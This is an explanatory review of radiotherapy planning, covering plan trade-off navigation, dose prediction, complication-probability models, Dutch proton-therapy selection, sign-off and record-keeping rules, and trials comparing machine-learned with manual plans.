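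Someone must first decide which requirements are goals and which are hard constraints, a step that Craft thinks researchers neglect. If the constraints are too tight, no plan can meet them, and if they are too loose, the software needs many more plans to cover the surface, including plans that nobody would use. Craft advises making anything negotiable a goal.

The user then explores the sample with sliders, one for each goal. As the user drags a slider, the software can work out which blend of stored plans best fits the request. It does not need to search for new beam intensities, because doses add up. Half the intensities of one plan plus half those of another give exactly the average of the two doses.

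*A Ray Tracing Technique for the Navigation on a Non-convex Pareto Front* (2020) describes the sliders developed at Fraunhofer ITWM, a German institute for applied mathematics. The user can select a value for a goal or restrict it to a range, and each slider shows how far its goal could still improve under the current restrictions. In the toy case, restricting the cord to 24 Gy would stop the parotid slider at 24 Gy. Loosening the cord restriction to 26 Gy would let the parotid slider go down to 21 Gy, so the user could see that allowing 2 Gy more to the cord can spare the parotid 3 Gy. If no plan meets the restrictions, the user has to loosen one of them.

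The average of two plans can break a dose-volume limit that both plans meet, but Craft considers this unlikely in practice. For example, a plan for treating the pancreas may have to keep the share of the stomach that receives 40 Gy or more below 10%. In nearly every usable plan, the high dose falls on the part of the stomach nearest the pancreas, so it also falls there in the average of two such plans.

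Turning a blend into machine instructions is harder. The sliders usually work with ideal beamlet intensities, so the dose can worsen in the conversion to leaf positions, as it did for some Erasmus-iCycle plans at Haukeland. If the stored plans already have leaf positions, a blend needs every leaf shape from each of its component plans and may take too long to deliver. *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning* (2012) describes a partial remedy, which is to blend only a few stored plans and so limit the number of shapes. In simulated random movements across the surface, such blends stayed close to the plan the user wants. Craft recommends choosing an ideal plan first and then converting it within a tolerance that the user sets. Scanned proton beams largely avoid the difficulty because the machine can deliver something very close to the blend.

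An oncologist who accepted 1 Gy more to the spinal cord in exchange for a lower parotid dose has to check whether the parotid dose is still lower after the plan is converted into positions for the collimator's metal leaves.

### Predicting the dose from past plans

Dose prediction gives a quicker, rougher idea of what a patient's anatomy allows. The model estimates a dose for every voxel but doesn't provide machine settings. Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadOncGym* that the available beams may be unable to produce the estimated dose.

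Planning software therefore looks for a deliverable dose close to the prediction, a step called dose mimicking. With p as the list of predicted voxel doses, the software has to

minimise the weighted difference between Ax and p.

Suppose a model predicts 22 Gy for both the cord and the parotid in the toy case. No plan can achieve this, because the parotid has to receive 27 Gy when the cord receives 22 Gy. If the tumour dose stays at 60 Gy and the software minimises the squared differences from the predicted doses with equal weights, the cord receives 24.3 Gy and the parotid 23.5 Gy. The plan exceeds the cord limit of 24 Gy, although the predicted dose was 2 Gy below it. Doubling the weight on the cord lowers its dose to 23.8 Gy, which meets the limit, and raises the parotid dose to 24.4 Gy.

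In practice, mimicking also depends on weights. Miao and colleagues built a public test environment with 60 head-and-neck patients and ten predictions for each. Their mimicking step has 12 weights, for the targets, the organs and the fall-off of dose around them. The software checks the clinical criteria only after this step, rather than imposing them as constraints during it. When a language model adjusted the weights for each case, the average violation of the criteria was about 0.6 Gy lower than with equal weights.

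When a person has made the plan, a prediction can also help a reviewer tell whether a high organ dose is due to anatomy or poor planning. With the cord at 24 Gy, the lowest possible parotid dose is 24 Gy for the first toy patient and 33 Gy for the second, whose cord lies closer to the beams. Under a fixed parotid goal of 26 Gy, a plan that gives the first patient's parotid 2 Gy more than necessary would pass, and the best possible plan for the second patient would fail. An accurate prediction for each patient would show both mistakes.

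Todd McNutt, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, recommends this use in a *Physics World* interview (Freeman, *Todd McNutt*). McNutt co-founded the company that developed Plan AI, a commercial prediction tool, and so has an interest in promoting such tools. But McNutt also warns that ordinary machine learning predicts the average dose for similar patients, so a clinic that aims for that dose will keep producing average plans. Plan AI therefore also predicts the best achievable dose and steers the search towards it.

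If a clinic's planners usually stop once the parotid dose is below 26 Gy, a model trained on their plans will predict a little under 26 Gy for the next patient, even where 18 Gy was possible. A reviewer who uses that prediction as a benchmark will then find that a 25 Gy plan agrees with it. Planners also compromise on the limits themselves. The expert reference plans in Miao and colleagues' test met only 73.7% of the individual clinical criteria. Anatomy may have forced some of those misses, but a model that copied such plans perfectly would reproduce the avoidable ones too.

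A hospital that uses a planning model developed elsewhere can also adopt its developers' priorities. The news site ecancer describes a model for cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, that its developers trained on 890 cases and compared with manual plans at five centres. At one centre, planners had protected organs even when this somewhat reduced target coverage, whereas the model's plans gave priority to coverage. The developers had chosen that priority deliberately, and it applies unless clinicians change it before the search.

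### From dose to the probability of a complication

Knowing that 1 Gy to the cord buys 1.5 Gy to the parotid does not tell an oncologist what 1.5 Gy is worth to the patient. Models of normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) estimate the chance of a particular side effect from the doses to the organs involved. Langendijk, Hoebers and colleagues (2021), in *National Protocol for Model-Based Selection for Proton Therapy*, give a simple one for dry mouth after treatment of head-and-neck cancer:

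NTCP = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), with S = −1.507 + 0.052 × D

D is the mean dose in gray to the parotid on the side away from the tumour. The result is the probability that a patient who had no dry mouth beforehand will report moderate or severe dry mouth six months after treatment.

At 24 Gy, S is −0.259 and the probability is 43.6%, compared with 41.7% at 22.5 Gy. If the parotid in the toy case is the one on the far side, accepting another gray to the cord therefore lowers the risk of dry mouth by about 1.9 percentage points. For a patient who already had a slightly dry mouth, the model adds 0.525 to S, which raises the probability at 24 Gy to 56.6%.

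These figures are much less certain than their decimal places make them look. *Dose-volume predictors of post-radiation xerostomia in head and neck cancer* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of dry mouth and rated only 17 as high quality. The mean dose to the far parotid was among the best-supported predictors, but the studies measured dry mouth in such different ways that the reviewers could not pool the results. Doses to neighbouring glands also rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which gland is responsible.

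Using a model to optimise plans can make its errors worse. Langendijk and colleagues describe an earlier model of swallowing problems that relied on the doses to one throat muscle and the upper larynx. Doctors in Groningen treated patients with plans that kept both doses low. When researchers tested the model on those patients, the larynx dose had almost no predictive value, which left the model with the dose to only one small muscle. A planning system using that model could have spared the muscle by moving dose into the mouth, which also matters for swallowing, so the team added the mouth dose to the model.

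Craft also notes that these models treat organs as independent when they are not. For example, the dose to the heart helps predict inflammation of the lungs. Perhaps for such reasons, most clinics have been slow to use probabilities in planning. Dalqvist, Rancati and colleagues (2025) write in *Validated prediction of xerostomia in a real-world population* that many still rely on the same dose limits for every patient, although the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements recommends reporting complication probabilities.

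### How the Netherlands selects patients for proton therapy

Dutch health insurance pays for proton therapy in head-and-neck cancer only if complication models predict enough benefit. Protons deposit less radiation on their way to the tumour than the X-rays (photons) of ordinary radiotherapy, but the equipment is scarce and expensive. The referring hospital makes the best photon plan it can, and a proton centre makes a proton plan for the same patient, as UMC Groningen's *Which patients can be referred?* explains. The difference between the two predicted probabilities then has to reach a published threshold, in percentage points:

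| Severity of complication | One complication | Two complications of that severity, added |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 or higher (moderate) | 10 | 15 |
| Grade 3 or higher (severe) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Grade 4 or higher (life-threatening) | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the far parotid receives 24 Gy in the photon plan and 10 Gy in the proton plan. Under the 2021 formula, the risk of dry mouth falls from 43.6% to 27.2%. The patient qualifies because this difference of 16.4 points is more than 10. If the photon plan gives the gland only 8 Gy, the risk is 25.1%, and even a proton plan with no dose to the gland would lower it by only 7 points, to 18.1%. Dry mouth alone could not justify protons for that patient. Hospitals do this calculation first to avoid making proton plans that cannot change the decision.

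The Netherlands Society of Radiation Oncology set the thresholds at its general assembly in July 2016. Patient groups and insurers discussed the draft protocol, the National Health Care Institute approved it in October 2017, and hospitals selected the first patients in January 2018. Langendijk and colleagues write that the thresholds for sums were "arbitrarily chosen", though with the frequency and burden of the side effects in mind.

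The protocol has since changed its models but kept these thresholds for grades 2 and 3. *Fast, Automated, Knowledge-Based Treatment Planning for Selecting Patients for Proton Therapy* applies them to the newer version. According to *A Decision Support Tool to Optimize Selection*, the updated protocol has four models, covering dry mouth and swallowing problems at grades 2 and 3, and uses the mean doses to eight organs.

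The change of model can reverse a decision. The current formula for grade 2 dry mouth, version 2.2, includes both parotids and the submandibular glands under the jaw:

S = −2.295 + 0.0996 × (√near parotid + √far parotid) + 0.0182 × submandibular glands

Dalqvist and colleagues print the current formula without the square roots, but *Comparing supervised and semi-supervised machine learning approaches in NTCP modeling* includes them, and without them a typical patient in Dalqvist's study would have a predicted risk of about 96%. With the square roots, if the same patient's far parotid dose falls from 24 to 10 Gy while the near parotid stays at 28 Gy and the submandibular glands at 55 Gy, the risk falls from 43.1% to 38.9%, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. A real proton plan would probably spare the other glands too, but this dose change alone, which was easily enough under the old formula,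 gives less than half the risk reduction needed under the current one.

Dalqvist and colleagues tested the current dry-mouth model on 674 patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. The model predicted dry mouth in 36.2% of them, but only 30.3% developed it. This matters less for the Dutch decision because some of the error cancels when one probability is subtracted from the other. Risk also rose slightly more steeply with dose than predicted, so the model may have underestimated the differences between plans.

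The model was poor at distinguishing patients who developed dry mouth from those who did not. Given one patient from each group, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who developed dry mouth 62% of the time, compared with 72% in the data used to build it and 50% by chance. Differences in the data explain part of the drop. Most Stockholm patients had no record of dry mouth before treatment, which is one of the model's inputs, and their gland doses were rather similar. Clinicians there also rated the symptom themselves, at anywhere from 5 to 24 months, whereas the Dutch patients filled in a questionnaire at six months.

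Under this rule, a large share of patients qualify for protons. In the first experience that Langendijk and colleagues cite, 141 of 227 patients had a plan comparison and 80 qualified. Tambas, van der Laan and colleagues report in *Proceedings to the 59th Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group* that 106 of 151 patients in a later group from Groningen qualified after comparison. They also tried to predict the result from the overlap between organs and targets, without making either plan. Of the patients their tool selected for protons, 94% qualified, but it found only 46% of all those who qualified.

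*A Decision-Making Method for Photon/Proton Selection for Nasopharyngeal Cancer* reports a similar attempt with predicted doses, which led to a different choice from manual planning in 3 of 48 cases. But for severe swallowing problems after protons, the average predicted risk was off by 4.8 points, nearly the entire Dutch threshold of 5, so close cases still need real plans.

### Whether a predicted benefit reaches the patient

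Two large randomised trials of protons for cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, reached different conclusions in 2026. *Proton beam therapy for oropharyngeal cancer (TORPEdO)*, by Thomson, Price and colleagues, reports a British trial that assigned 205 patients to protons or photons. After a year, average scores for saliva, swallowing and related functions were 78.3 with protons and 77.1 with photons, not a meaningful difference. About 2% of each group still needed a feeding tube. Severe weight loss was more common with protons (18% against 6%), but the combined measure of tube feeding and weight loss did not differ significantly.

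The proton plans did lower the doses to the salivary glands and swallowing muscles. ASTRO's *Intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) matches proton therapy in patient-reported outcomes* (2025) reports Thomson's conclusion that a lower dose "seems to be necessary but not sufficient" for a benefit that patients notice. Comparing plans by organ dose alone can therefore be misleading.

The American trial, reported by Frank, Busse and colleagues in *Proton versus photon radiotherapy for patients with oropharyngeal cancer in the USA*, was more favourable to protons. Among 440 randomised patients, those given protons had less severe dry mouth (33% against 45%), fewer severe swallowing problems (31% against 49%) and less tube feeding (27% against 40%). Timing probably explains part of the contrast, since the American advantage in tube feeding was at the end of treatment and the British trial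 assessed patients a year later. The American comparison is also less clean, since *Evolving role of proton therapy in contemporary oncology* reports that 23% of patients switched treatment after randomisation, largely because of insurance coverage.

Neither trial tests the Dutch rule directly, because both enrolled patients by cancer type and stage rather than predicted benefit. The Danish trial DAHANCA 35 comes closer because it compares a photon and a proton plan for each candidate and randomises only those with a predicted benefit, as *Factors associated with participation in a proton therapy clinical trial* describes. If protons fail to reduce dry mouth and swallowing problems even in that group, the case for selecting patients by model will be much weaker.

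The Netherlands has extended the approach to other cancers. For lung cancer, its health authority has adopted a model that predicts two-year mortality partly from the mean heart dose, after the nationwide validation in *Patient selection for proton therapy in lung cancer* (2026). For oesophageal cancer, *National indication protocol for proton radiotherapy* (2025) reports that a registry is still collecting outcomes.

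### Who sets the trade-off and what happens to the alternatives

Whoever moves the sliders makes the value judgement. Craft argues that this should be the oncologist, but notes that American physicians usually saw the plan only at the end. A planner who moves the sliders may stop at a plan that meets the written goals, even though the oncologist would have chosen one from another part of the surface. Critics of sliders prefer fixed procedures because these make plans more consistent. Craft replies that patients differ in anatomy and health, and that the choice between a higher chance of cure and a lower chance of complications also depends on what the patient wants.

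With a ranked list, the people who wrote it make the judgement about trade-offs. In dose prediction, that judgement comes from the planners and physicians behind the training plans and from whoever set the mimicking weights, and it may not be written down anywhere. The Dutch thresholds are the easiest to dispute because they express the trade-off in numbers. Under them, a 5-point reduction in severe complications is equivalent to a 10-point reduction in moderate ones. A patient with a 9-point reduction in moderate dry mouth and a 4-point reduction in severe swallowing problems meets neither threshold, and the protocol never adds reductions across grades.

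The methods also differ in how much a later reviewer can learn about the rejected plans. Dutch selection always produces a photon plan and a proton plan, so the main rejected alternative exists, along with the numbers used to reject it. Slider software computes a sample of alternatives. Craft's review covers computing and exploring them in detail but does not discuss keeping them after the choice. Ranked optimisation produces only one final plan. Miao and colleagues' environment has one setting that keeps every set of weights the language model tried, with the resulting scores, and another that archives the plans with the best trade-offs. Both are meant to help the model choose its next step, but a physicist could also use them to see which plans it did not choose.

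## What is recorded and signed at each step

Professional guidelines, file formats and laws set out what a clinic has to record about a plan and who has to sign it, but some clinics do less. *AAPM task group report 275.S* cites a 2015 assessment in which only 82 of 114 responding institutions carried out a physics review of new plans.

### A complete planning directive

Much of the record is already in the planning directive for that type of case before the patient arrives. The prostate directive in Court and colleagues consists of target doses, organ limits and margins.

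For the prostate PTV, the median dose (D50%) must be within 1% of 60 Gy (59.4 to 60.6 Gy), and D98% must be at least 57 Gy. D2%, the dose that the hottest 2% of the target receives or exceeds, must not exceed 64.2 Gy, and planners should aim for 63 Gy. If the oncologist also treats the seminal vesicles or the pelvic lymph nodes, half of each of those PTVs must receive at least 47 Gy and 98% at least 44.65 Gy. The nodes have a 5 mm margin in every direction.

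The organ limits give the largest volume that may receive each dose or more:

| Organ | Dose | Mandatory limit | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum | 24 Gy | 80% | 70% |
| Rectum | 32 Gy | 65% | 51% |
| Rectum | 40 Gy | 50% | 38% |
| Rectum | 48 Gy | 35% | 27% |
| Rectum | 52 Gy | 30% | none |
| Rectum | 56 Gy | 15% | none |
| Rectum | 60 Gy | 3% | 1% |
| Bladder | 40 Gy | 50% | none |
| Bladder | 48 Gy | 25% | none |
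| Bladder | 60 Gy | 15% | 5% |
| Heads of the thigh bones | 40 Gy | 50% | 5% |
| Bowel | 40 Gy | 70 cc | 17 cc |
| Bowel | 48 Gy | 6 cc | 0.5 cc |
| Bowel | 52 Gy | 0 cc | none |
| Penile bulb | 22 Gy | none | below 50% |
| Penile bulb | 48 Gy | none | 10% |

The penile bulb has no mandatory limit, so a plan could give all of it 48 Gy and still comply. Unlike Haukeland's wish-list, the directive also doesn't rank its goals. If a plan can meet the optimal dose value for either the rectum or the bladder but not both, the oncologist has to choose.

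The tables give total doses but not the number of fractions (treatment sessions). The patient's prescription has to include that number, because 60 Gy in 20 fractions is a stronger treatment than 60 Gy in 30.

### Six approvals and what should void them

Xia and colleagues expect a signature or a recorded check at each of these points:

| Point | Who signs | What it fixes | What should void it |
|---|---|---|---|
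| Request | Oncologist | Treatment site, patient position, scan instructions | A different site, position or scan |
| Contours | Oncologist | Outlines of targets and organs at risk | A redrawn outline or changed margin |
| Prescription | Oncologist | Site and side, technique, energy, dose per fraction, number of fractions | A change to any of these |
| Plan | Oncologist | Machine settings and the resulting dose | A change to the dose, contours or prescription |
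| Physics review | Medical physicist | Agreement between plan, prescription and treatment record | A new version of the plan, or a change in the transferred settings |
| Release to the machine | Radiation therapist, who records a check | The plan, reference images and schedule for treatment | Withdrawal of any earlier approval |

When software automates the whole chain, as in the Radiation Planning Assistant, the oncologist approves the targets, prescription and margins together in the request form, before any contour exists. Each numerical field accepts only a limited range, which stops wildly wrong entries but not plausible ones. For example, the form accepted 66 Gy when the directive called for 60 Gy.

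The guideline states only two of the rules in the table's last column: a change in dose makes a new plan, and a revoked approval stops treatment. The other entries follow from what each signer relied on. If a planner redraws the rectum after the oncologist has approved the plan, the beams and the dose in the body stay the same, so on a narrow reading there is no new plan. But the rectum's curve on the dose-volume histogram is no longer the one the oncologist approved.

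One exception in the guideline looks risky. A change in the number of fractions, with the same dose per fraction, needs documentation but no new plan check. This is reasonable for a patient who stops treatment early. But if the oncologist adds two 3 Gy fractions to the 60 Gy prostate course, the total dose and every organ dose rise by 10%, to a total of 66 Gy. Tissue that would have received 54.5 Gy now receives 60 Gy. The directive allows up to 30% of the rectum to receive 52 Gy, so a plan that met every limit before the change could now give 60 Gy to far more than 3% of the rectum.

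At later approvals, reviewers may check only whether the plan matches what someone has already signed. Clarity PSO's *RO-ILS Themed Report* (2021), based on a US incident-reporting system, describes an oncologist who intended three fractions of 8 Gy but entered two. The software kept the total at 24 Gy and raised each fraction to 12 Gy. The oncologist approved the prescription and then the plan, and a second physicist approved the plan because it matched the prescription. The oncologist noticed the mistake during the first fraction, when the patient received 12 Gy instead of 8 Gy.

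In another case from the same report, colleagues noted that a prescription conflicted with the planning directive, but the contours still went to the planner, who used the wrong dose. The clinic's policy was to hold the contours until someone had resolved such comments. An independent physics check caught the error, and staff had to plan the treatment again.

### Approval status, locking and versions

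Planning systems exchange plans as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images and related data. *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), published by the trade association NEMA, defines four approval fields: status, reviewer's name, date and time. The status is APPROVED if a reviewer recorded that the plan met "an implied criterion", REJECTED if a reviewer recorded that it failed to meet one, and UNAPPROVED if nobody has recorded a review.

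DICOM's approval fields do not show whether the reviewer judged the plan's medical merits or its technical soundness, because the criterion is only implied. They have no place for the reviewer's role or reasons, and they hold only one name, although both an oncologist and a physicist have to approve the plan. An approved or rejected plan must include the name, date and time fields, but DICOM allows software to leave them empty if it does not know the values.

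An exported plan file shows the approval status at the time the software created the file. If an oncologist approves a plan at 10:00, the planner exports it at 10:15, and the oncologist withdraws approval at noon because of a gap in the rectum contour, the exported file still shows APPROVED. Staff at the treatment machine therefore need the current status from the treatment record system.

Planning systems commonly lock a plan once someone has approved it. To change it, a user has to withdraw the approval or edit a copy. The copy is a new version with its own unique identifier, and it needs its own approvals.

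The software and the clinic's access rules have to protect against tampering, because the four approval fields contain nothing that would reveal it. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) states that a separate approval record, used for protocols, neither secures the approved content nor authenticates the approver. The Radiotherapy Board's *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* (2020), which is guidance for British departments, calls for personal passwords and timestamped entries, and warns that an electronic signature is only as secure as the processes and technology behind it.

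A clinic may also need the record after it has retired the planning system. Xia and colleagues recommend a plan report in a format that is hard to alter, such as PDF. It should contain the prescription, the beam settings, the dose calculation method, any warning messages, the dose-volume histograms with their goals, and the version of the planning system. Their guideline lists the plan's unique identifier, its revision date, the planner's name and the physician's dated approval as optional. A report could therefore meet the minimum without showing who approved the plan, and the reader would have to find that in the treatment record system.

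### Standard names for organs and targets

A reader of the record also has to know which structure each number refers to. The AAPM's Task Group 263 (TG-263) found that institutions called the left optic nerve OPTICN_L, LOPTIC and ON_L, among other names (Mayo, Moran and colleagues, *Standardizing Nomenclatures in Radiation Oncology*, 2018). A colleague can probably work out what these mean, but a script that looks for the standard name, OpticNrv_L, may find nothing and skip the check.

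TG-263 provides names for 717 structures. The names have at most 16 characters, so that most vendors' systems can display them, and the side comes last, as in Lung_L. A tilde marks part of an organ, so Lungs~ can mean that the scan was too short to include all of both lungs. If a limit allows 37% of the lungs to receive 20 Gy, reviewers should not compare it with a percentage of Lungs~. An initial z marks a structure drawn only to steer the optimisation, which reviewers should not use to judge dose.

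The task group could not agree on one standard for target names, so it set the order of the parts within a name. In the prostate directive's PTVp_6000, the p stands for the primary tumour and 6000 is the dose in centigray (hundredths of a gray). The group prefers PTV_High, partly because some clinics prescribe in gray and others in centigray. The software in Court and colleagues' study uses the name PTV6000cGy for the same target.

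The standard parts of a target name don't give the margin around the CTV, but a clinic can add its own information after a caret, as in PTVp_6000^3mm. Court and colleagues tried the label PTV6000cGy_NonStandardMargin, which, at 28 characters, exceeds TG-263's limit.

*Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models* (2025) attributes the limited adoption of standardized names to old datasets, differences between vendors and institutions, scarce resources and doubts about the benefit. But *Perceptions on and roadblocks to implementation of standardized nomenclature in radiation oncology* (2024) cites a group that introduced templates in phases and raised its share of compliant structures from 68.2% to 97.8% in 26 months.

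### Choosing what to check by risk

A physicist could check hundreds of details in a plan and its chart. AAPM's *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy* (2020), usually called TG-275, selects which ones to check according to risk. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a process can go wrong, scores each one for how often it happens, how much harm it does and how easily it escapes notice, and multiplies the three scores. An error that scores 3 for frequency, 9 for harm and 8 for escaping notice gets 216, so it ranks well above a common but minor and obvious error that scores 8, 2 and 2 and gets 32.

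*Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review* reports 112 highest-risk failure modes for the first review of photon and electron plans, another 24 specific to proton plans, 55 for the checks during and at the end of treatment, and 48 for high-dose-rate brachytherapy, in which a radioactive source travels through tubes inside the patient. *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* counts 151 recommended checks for the first photon or electron review, while the chart-checking tool's count is 135, so the total depends somewhat on how one divides the list.

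Risk scores of this kind are largely expert estimates. The task group also used a survey of current practice, which 1,526 people answered (a 33% response rate). The resulting list gives reasoned guidance on which errors to look for, but it does not show that reviewers will find them. Court and colleagues, who tested whether reviewers find planted errors, note that TG-275 classes wrong prescriptions and wrong PTV margins as high-risk failures. TG-275 also describes margins as often very hard for physicists to review and suggests automated tools for checking them.

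Xia and colleagues wrote their minimum guideline partly for clinics with fewer resources. They move some of TG-275's checks from the physicist to planners and therapists, who can catch certain errors earlier.

### What the law requires in Britain and the United States

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* apply in England, Wales and Scotland to all radiotherapy, whether the radiation comes from an accelerator, an implanted source or a radioactive drug. Before a patient is treated, a practitioner, who must be a registered health professional, must have judged that the exposure offers a sufficient net benefit and authorised it. If it is not practicable for the practitioner to authorise the exposure, an operator may do so under the practitioner's guidelines. The practitioner must ensure that every target has an individual plan and that doses to other tissue are as low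 as reasonably practicable for the purpose of the treatment.

Operators are people the employer entitles to carry out practical parts of the work. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* counts treatment planning as one of these parts, so planners are legally responsible for what they do.

The Radiotherapy Board explains that a person who signs accepts responsibility for a specific task. People should not sign for work they can't control or lack the training or tools to do. A department's written procedure may make either the practitioner or a trained dosimetrist responsible for the organ contours, but under the American guideline the oncologist must approve every contour.

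For simple standard treatments, the Board allows an operator to authorise the finished plan against a clear protocol. If someone may have to modify the plan to balance risks and benefits, only a practitioner can approve it. In automated planning, an operator could perhaps authorise a prostate plan that met every optimal value in the directive, but a plan that exceeded a rectum limit to cover the target would need a practitioner's approval. The Board published this guidance before the latest changes to the law.

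*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since October 2024, add software to the legal definition of equipment and require each site's inventory to list the current version of its software and the year of installation. They also require employers to have procedures for amending and cancelling referrals.

US federal law has a narrower signature rule. eCFR's *Written directives* requires an authorised user, normally a physician, to sign and date a written directive before any therapeutic dose from "byproduct material", meaning the kinds of radioactive material the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses. A written directive is a prescription for one patient. For treatment with an external radioactive source, it states the site, total dose, dose per fraction and number of fractions. For gamma radiosurgery, it states the total dose, site and target coordinates.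 A written directive contains much less than a planning directive and does not have to include contours, margins or organ limits.

The authorised user must sign any revision before the next fraction. If waiting would endanger the patient, an oral revision is enough, but the user must sign a written version within 48 hours.

The federal rule does not cover X-rays from a linear accelerator. It requires a written directive for iodine-125 seeds implanted to treat prostate cancer, which the regulator mentions in the background to its 2002 rule (on govinfo), but not for 60 Gy delivered by an accelerator for the same disease. States regulate accelerators, and professional guidelines recommend a similar signed prescription.

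The US Food and Drug Administration regulates planning software separately, as a medical device. Manufacturers usually obtain clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance applies to the product and its intended use, so it does not replace approval of an individual patient's plan.

### Could an outsider reconstruct the choice?

An outside physicist with the full record of a 60 Gy prostate plan could recalculate the dose, check it against every limit and see who approved the plan and when. The physicist might find, for example, that the plan meets the mandatory rectum limit at 60 Gy but misses the optimal value of 1%.

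The physicist probably could not tell why from the approved file. The patient's anatomy may have made 1% impossible, the oncologist may have preferred better target coverage, or the planner may have stopped as soon as the plan met the mandatory limits. If the planner had also tried and rejected a plan that brought the rectum down to 1% but left the target's D98% at 56 Gy, below the required 57 Gy, the physicist could see how much target coverage the extra sparing would have sacrificed.

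Clinics have little obligation to keep such a plan. Xia and colleagues' list of report contents omits rejected plans and the objectives and weights the planner tried. DICOM can mark a stored plan as REJECTED but has no approval field for the reason. British practitioners must consider alternative techniques that involve less radiation or none, but the rules on justification and planning do not require them to compare several plans for the same technique.

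The reasons a plan misses a goal can also easily go unrecorded. Xia and colleagues ask the planner to document any compromise agreed with the oncologist, but not specifically the reasons for it. The British government's guidance recommends recording deviations from protocols, but is not binding.

Even the software may be hard to identify. The recommended plan report includes the version of the planning system, but a separate model may have drawn the contours or predicted the dose, and its developer can update it independently. The British inventory lists the version now in use at the site, so someone investigating a two-year-old plan would need an old copy. If nobody kept the software's draft contours, the investigator could not tell whether an error came from the software or from a person's edits.

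A planning log could automatically store rejected plans, model versions and changes to objectives. The oncologist would still have to write down why a missed goal was acceptable, preferably when approving the plan, because an explanation written after a complication may be influenced by hindsight.

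## Trials and comparisons of automated and manual plans

Several hospitals have tested automated planning by having a planner and a computer program each make a plan for the same patient. The oncologist, usually without knowing which plan is which, judges whether each is acceptable for treatment and chooses between them.

### When the choice decides the treatment

The best-known early test was at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) compared machine-learned and human plans for 100 men with prostate cancer. The software had learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients. According to UHN (2021), the hospital's parent organisation, the software found the earlier patients most similar to each new one and inferred a suitable dose from their plans. People still drew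 the contours, so the study tested only planning.

*AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (Bassett, 2021) describes a two-phase comparison of machine and human plans. In the first phase, a simulation, seven oncologists compared machine plans with the human plans that 50 men had already received. In the second, nine oncologists made the same comparison for 50 men awaiting treatment, and each man received the plan his oncologist chose. The oncologists did not know the source of the plans in either phase. The article also reports how often the oncologists chose the plan that complied better with clinical guidelines.

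| | Simulation | Real treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plans rated acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine plan chosen over human plan | 83% | 61% | 72% |
| Better plan chosen, whatever its source | 85% | 72% | |

The oncologists found the machine's plans about as acceptable as before, but chose them much less often once the chosen plan would be used to treat the patient. Assuming 50 independent choices in each phase, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 5 to 39 percentage points, so some drop is likely but its size is very uncertain.

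One possible reason is that different doctors took part. Bassett reports that two of the nine oncologists in the second phase accounted for most of the preference for human plans. If those two did an average share of the work, they judged plans for about 11 of the 50 patients. If they had chosen the human plan every time, that alone would explain about 18 of the 22 points.

The machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases, according to UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), which reports a talk by Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team. Oncologists chose the machine's plan in 92% of these cases in the simulation, but in only 71% when treatment depended on the choice. The human planners may also have worked harder on plans for patients who were still to be treated, but the similar results in both phases suggest that their plans had not caught up with the machine's.

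These percentages imply that in the other 20% of cases, where the human plan was better, oncologists chose it roughly 57% of the time in the simulation and 76% in real treatment. They therefore chose human plans more often in real treatment whether or not those plans were better. More careful comparison alone should also have led them to choose the better machine plans more often. But the estimates for the human plans rest on only about ten patients per phase.

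Doctors may still prefer human plans in a blinded comparison if they recognise the style of a plan. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Thomas Purdie, the study's senior author, says that when the two plans were of comparable quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. A doctor could do this without distrusting computers. *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer* (Gormely, 2021) reports that the researchers also asked the oncologists which plan they thought the machine had made. *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* (Ridley) quotes the researchers' conclusion that a change in the physicians' "perception and preference" was the main cause of the drop. The oncologists' guesses are hard to interpret as evidence for this, because a doctor who likes a plan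 may assume that a colleague made it.

Berlin may have been too harsh in his talk when he described the rejection of better machine plans as misjudgement, because "better" here means closer to the guidelines. Neha Vapiwala, an oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, told Bassett that a doctor may have seen how similar patients fared and have good reason to reject a plan that looks perfect on paper. The study did not follow the patients' outcomes, so it can't show who was right.

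A later study at the same hospital found no clear preference for machine-learned or manual plans. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) enrolled 61 children and adults due to receive 54 Gy for a brain tumour. Each patient's own oncologist usually chose among one machine-learned plan and two manual plans, though six patients had only one manual plan. The oncologists picked the machine-learned plan 36% of the time, compared with about 35% expected from random choice. The 61% in the prostate study was a better result for the software, since random choice would have given 50%, but with 50 patients it is not clearly above chance.

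The oncologists rated 54 of 58 automated plans (93%) and 103 of 110 manual plans (94%) acceptable. The automated plans gave the healthy brain 1 Gy less on average and took 46 minutes less to make, but gave the lenses of the eyes slightly more dose. The team excluded tumours that extended outside the skull because the software could not make acceptable plans for them, so the results do not apply to those tumours.

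Tsang and colleagues removed the beam arrangement and optimisation settings from every plan before review, but the oncologists still identified the machine-generated plan in 28 of 58 attempts (48%). They reported a p-value of 0.084 and called this a weak trend. A direct test of 28 correct guesses against the 35% expected by chance gives a p-value closer to 0.04. Removing the labels and settings therefore probably did not fully conceal which plans were machine-generated.

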